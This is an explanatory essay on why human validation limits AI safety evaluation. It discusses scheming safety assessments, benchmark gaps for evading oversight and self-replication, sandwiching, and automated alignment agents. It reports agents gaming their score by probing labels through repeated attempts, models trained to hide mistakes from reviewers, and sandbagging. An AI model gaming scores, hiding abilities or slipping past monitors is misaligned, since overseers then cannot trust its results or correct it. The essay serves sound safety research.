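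A more decisive test would check whether the ideas that experts reject work. Researchers would mix proposals from people and models, hide who wrote them, have experts mark them, and then carry out a random sample of the rejected ones. If experts overlook good ideas from models, the models' rejected proposals should succeed more often than the rejected human ones. With 50 rejected proposals tested from each group, success rates of 25% for models and 5% for people would differ by almost three standard errors. If both groups succeeded 5% of the time, the experts would be judging models' proposals about as well as human ones, and low marks for the models would reflect a real gap in quality.

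The follow-up is practical where success is quick to measure, as in the speedrun, where a full training run takes less than two minutes. An evaluation design takes weeks to build, and a research direction may take years. AI companies could save time by using their records of past experiments. They could ask models and researchers to predict which unpublished ideas had worked, then score the predictions as ForecastBench does. But those records cover only ideas that someone thought worth trying. To find out whether a model can identify valuable ideas that people would dismiss, a company would have to run some experiments that its own researchers advise against.

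## Safety research that has no answer key

A company can run an experiment to find out whether an idea its researchers dismiss would speed up training, but it can't safely test whether a very capable model would turn against people if it had the chance. Much safety research therefore has no answer that reviewers could check in advance, so human validation may exclude the most safety-relevant work in particular.

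### Research that experiments can check, and research that they can't

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith sorts it by how people can evaluate it. Some of it aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats. Some resembles ordinary science, where researchers interpret an experiment and test their interpretation with another experiment. He calls the rest conceptual, because people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it.

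One experimental task is to find out whether training a model to write insecure code makes it misbehave in other ways. Researchers tried this in 2025 and found that it did. Anyone who doubts their explanation can test it by training another model.

One conceptual task is writing the safety case for a new model, which is the argument that the evidence as a whole justifies using it. Two experts may agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the tests cover the ways the model could fail. The company has to decide without any further result to settle their disagreement.

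Carlsmith divides research by whether people can test it, not by how much insight it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research. He thinks people have a weak record of judging work they can't test, and cites the lasting disagreements in philosophy and in forecasts of the distant future.

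He is still fairly hopeful, because experiments can improve how people judge arguments. Researchers could plant a subtle mistake in a philosophical argument, find readers who miss it, and see whether AI help lets them find it. The planted mistake serves as the answer key, so this works only for mistakes that somebody knows how to plant.

### Why nobody can mark a safety assessment

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are less hopeful in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to assess the next. The result is an overall safety assessment: an estimate of the probability that the new system isn't scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Researchers have to base this estimate on indirect measures, such as the system's honesty in tests, and then judge how much they can infer from these about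 its behaviour when the stakes are real.

Safety researchers also have to combine evidence that may share a flaw. Suppose a model is as likely as not to be scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, so its probability is about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and provide no evidence either way, the probability is about 5%. Treating the papers as independent may therefore understate the risk by a factor of about 50, even if each paper is sound given its assumptions.

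Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI research to be harder to spot than mistakes in human research, partly because developers train models to win reviewers' approval. Suppose a model's reports contain 100 mistakes, of which reviewers would notice 80. If training removes those 80, the work improves, but reviewers can no longer distinguish it from perfect work. Later experiments would expose the other 20 in most sciences, but in alignment the first sign of a mistake could be a catastrophe.

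### The study of 194,955 questions

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) reports a gap in benchmarks that seems to fit the worry about validation. The Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act lists 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies that may create serious risks, and the paper counts how many benchmark questions test each one. It finds none for three capabilities central to losing control of AI: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and automated AI research.

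The 194,955 questions came from Humanity's Last Exam and five benchmarks that appear in the public documents of leading AI developers. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by what each one tested, and the researchers compared three AI models' labels with the experts'. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely, scoring 0.75 on capabilities after allowing for chance, so the researchers used it to label all the questions.

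Some of its labels look wrong. For example, it classed 1,852 of the 2,500 academic questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. But such errors overstate the benchmarks' coverage, so they can't explain the zeros. The zeros are also plausible, since nobody would expect a general-knowledge exam to test whether a model can copy itself.

A solvability filter can only remove tasks that somebody has proposed. Prandi and colleagues examined finished benchmarks, so their results don't show that anyone proposed a task on evading oversight or that reviewers rejected one. To detect a filter, they would also have needed the rejected tasks, like the ones OpenAI's reviewers rated for SWE-bench.

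The choice of benchmarks explains much of the gap. All six use questions and answers, so a model can describe how to copy itself but can't do it. The researchers deliberately left out coding and mathematics tests, and acknowledge that companies also commission confidential evaluations from organisations such as METR. RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, wasn't among the six either. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, later applied the finding to "the entire public benchmark corpus", but six benchmarks are far too few to support that claim.

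### Sandwiching

Researchers can study supervision without an answer key by choosing tasks that do have one and withholding it from the supervisors. Cotra proposed one such design, sandwiching, in 2021. It uses a model whose ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then grade the result. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound advice from a model trained on both good and bad medical writing, and doctors would judge how well they did.

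*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested a simplified version with existing answer keys in place of experts. Participants answered either 100 specialist exam questions or 100 questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which they had only five minutes to consult. They could question a chatbot that made frequent mistakes. With its help they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had without it.

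These results come from four people per test. Each group originally had five, but the researchers excluded one who had beaten the model unaided. On the exam questions, the excluded person scored 84%, against 57% for the others. The exclusion makes sense because the design requires supervisors who know less than the model, but it leaves little evidence about supervisors who are nearly as good as the model.

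Sandwiching can test supervision only up to the experts' level, because their verdict is the standard. If a new method lets non-experts give a right answer where the experts are mistaken, the experts will mark it wrong. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the measure of success as the gap between non-experts' and experts' performance as supervisors. Once that gap is zero, the experiment cannot measure further improvement.

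Whether this matters depends on the goal. Carlsmith wants AI that does alignment research as well as the best people, and experts could in principle confirm that by marking its work. He doubts the same methods would work much beyond that level. A large team of untrained online workers probably couldn't judge new work in string theory, even with AI systems debating it for them, and human physicists might be just as unable to judge superhuman string theory.

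He suggests extrapolating instead. Researchers could train a model on easy problems, check whether it also does well on harder ones that people can still mark, and treat the result as evidence about problems that nobody can mark. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can confirm that the extrapolation holds without a way to judge the hardest problems.

### AI agents that work for a score

Where alignment research has a numerical score, AI agents can already do a lot of it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 to work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's unreliable labels. The problem resembles that of people supervising AI more capable than themselves. The score is the performance gap recovered:

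PGR = (student − teacher) / (best − teacher)

Here "student" is the accuracy of the strong model trained on the weak model's labels, "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, and "best" is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If teacher is 60% and best is 80%, a student score of 70% gives a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. Some agents exploited their unlimited attempts. For example, an agent could learn the correct label by changing one answer and seeing whether its score rose. The researchers had not foreseen any of the agents' tricks.

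The gains carried over unevenly. The agents' best method also worked for checking mathematics and code, while another worked for mathematics but failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, which could have been chance.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) obtained wider transfer in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to retrain a small model. A method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks so that failing to improve any of them gave zero. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed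 between 26% and 96% of the gap.

For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced nearly all the faults when tested with Petri, an open-source tool for provoking bad behaviour in simulated conversations. Testing on several benchmarks seems to have mattered, because agents that optimised for only one didn't find methods that generalised.

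The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults the researchers tackled. But the researchers had at most eight hours to propose a method and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck, as some apparent gains on the NanoGPT speedrun did. The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human ideas they are compared with. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed 20% on average, but Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human one.

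In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is weaker evidence of transfer, because Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same Petri audit that was used to measure its result. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

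Both experiments could have detected a method better than any that people would devise, because nobody had to approve the ideas behind it. Human limits still affect what the experiments can measure, because people choose the score. A benchmark for deception covers only the kinds of deception its designers thought of, and Chen and colleagues note that rare or new faults may have no benchmark at all. For now, people can also check the methods as well as their scores. Wen and colleagues found that understanding the agents' ideas took far less time than inventing them would have, but they expect that to change if developers reward agents only for results.

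### Dangerous abilities can have visible outcomes

Several abilities missing from the six benchmarks are easy to score. An evaluator can tell whether a model has copied itself to another computer by looking for the running copy. To test evasion of oversight, the evaluator can tell a model to take a forbidden action and count how often the monitors miss it. The UK institute showed with its hardened network that designers can test hacking this way without knowing a solution, and the NanoGPT speedrun tests one kind of AI research in the same way.

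A model doesn't need to be superhuman to be dangerous. Thousands of copies of a model with the skill of an ordinary criminal hacker could do great harm, even if no copy did anything a person couldn't. If a company promises stronger safeguards once a model matches a skilled hacker, it can use tasks that skilled hackers have solved to tell when that happens. The test's ceiling becomes a problem only if the company wants to show that a model that passes every task is still below some higher level of danger.

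Loss of control may be such a case. Carlsmith expects that any AI able to cause it could also do alignment research as well as the best people. If so, a model that clearly falls short of the best people at this research probably can't cause loss of control yet, and human-validated tests can show that it falls short. Those tests would stop being informative at about the capability level where loss of control becomes possible.

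Low scores are reassuring only if the model tried to do well. A model that deliberately hides its ability, which researchers call sandbagging, can fail easy tasks as well as hard ones, so removing the solvability filter would not solve this problem.

### Which safety questions have a human ceiling

| Question | What settles it | Does human ability limit the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model break into this network or copy itself? | The outcome | No |
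| Does a training method lower a measured rate of deception? | The benchmark score | No |
| Does that benchmark capture the deception that matters? | Expert judgement | Yes |
| Can non-experts supervise a more capable model? | Experts' marks | Yes, at the experts' level |
| Is a new argument about the risks of AI sound? | Expert judgement | Yes |
| Is the next model safe enough to use? | Judgement of all the evidence | Yes |

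The worry that human validation limits measurement is therefore largely right for safety judgements, though mostly wrong for dangerous capabilities. Even for safety judgements, a solvability filter seldom causes the limit. METR's judgement tasks show that designers can include such work in a test, but people still have to mark it, so allowing harder tasks would not raise the highest level of capability the test can measure.

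A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know, for example, both whether the model can break into a network and whether it would do so unasked. The developer can measure the first, however capable the model becomes, but has to rely on judgement for the second.
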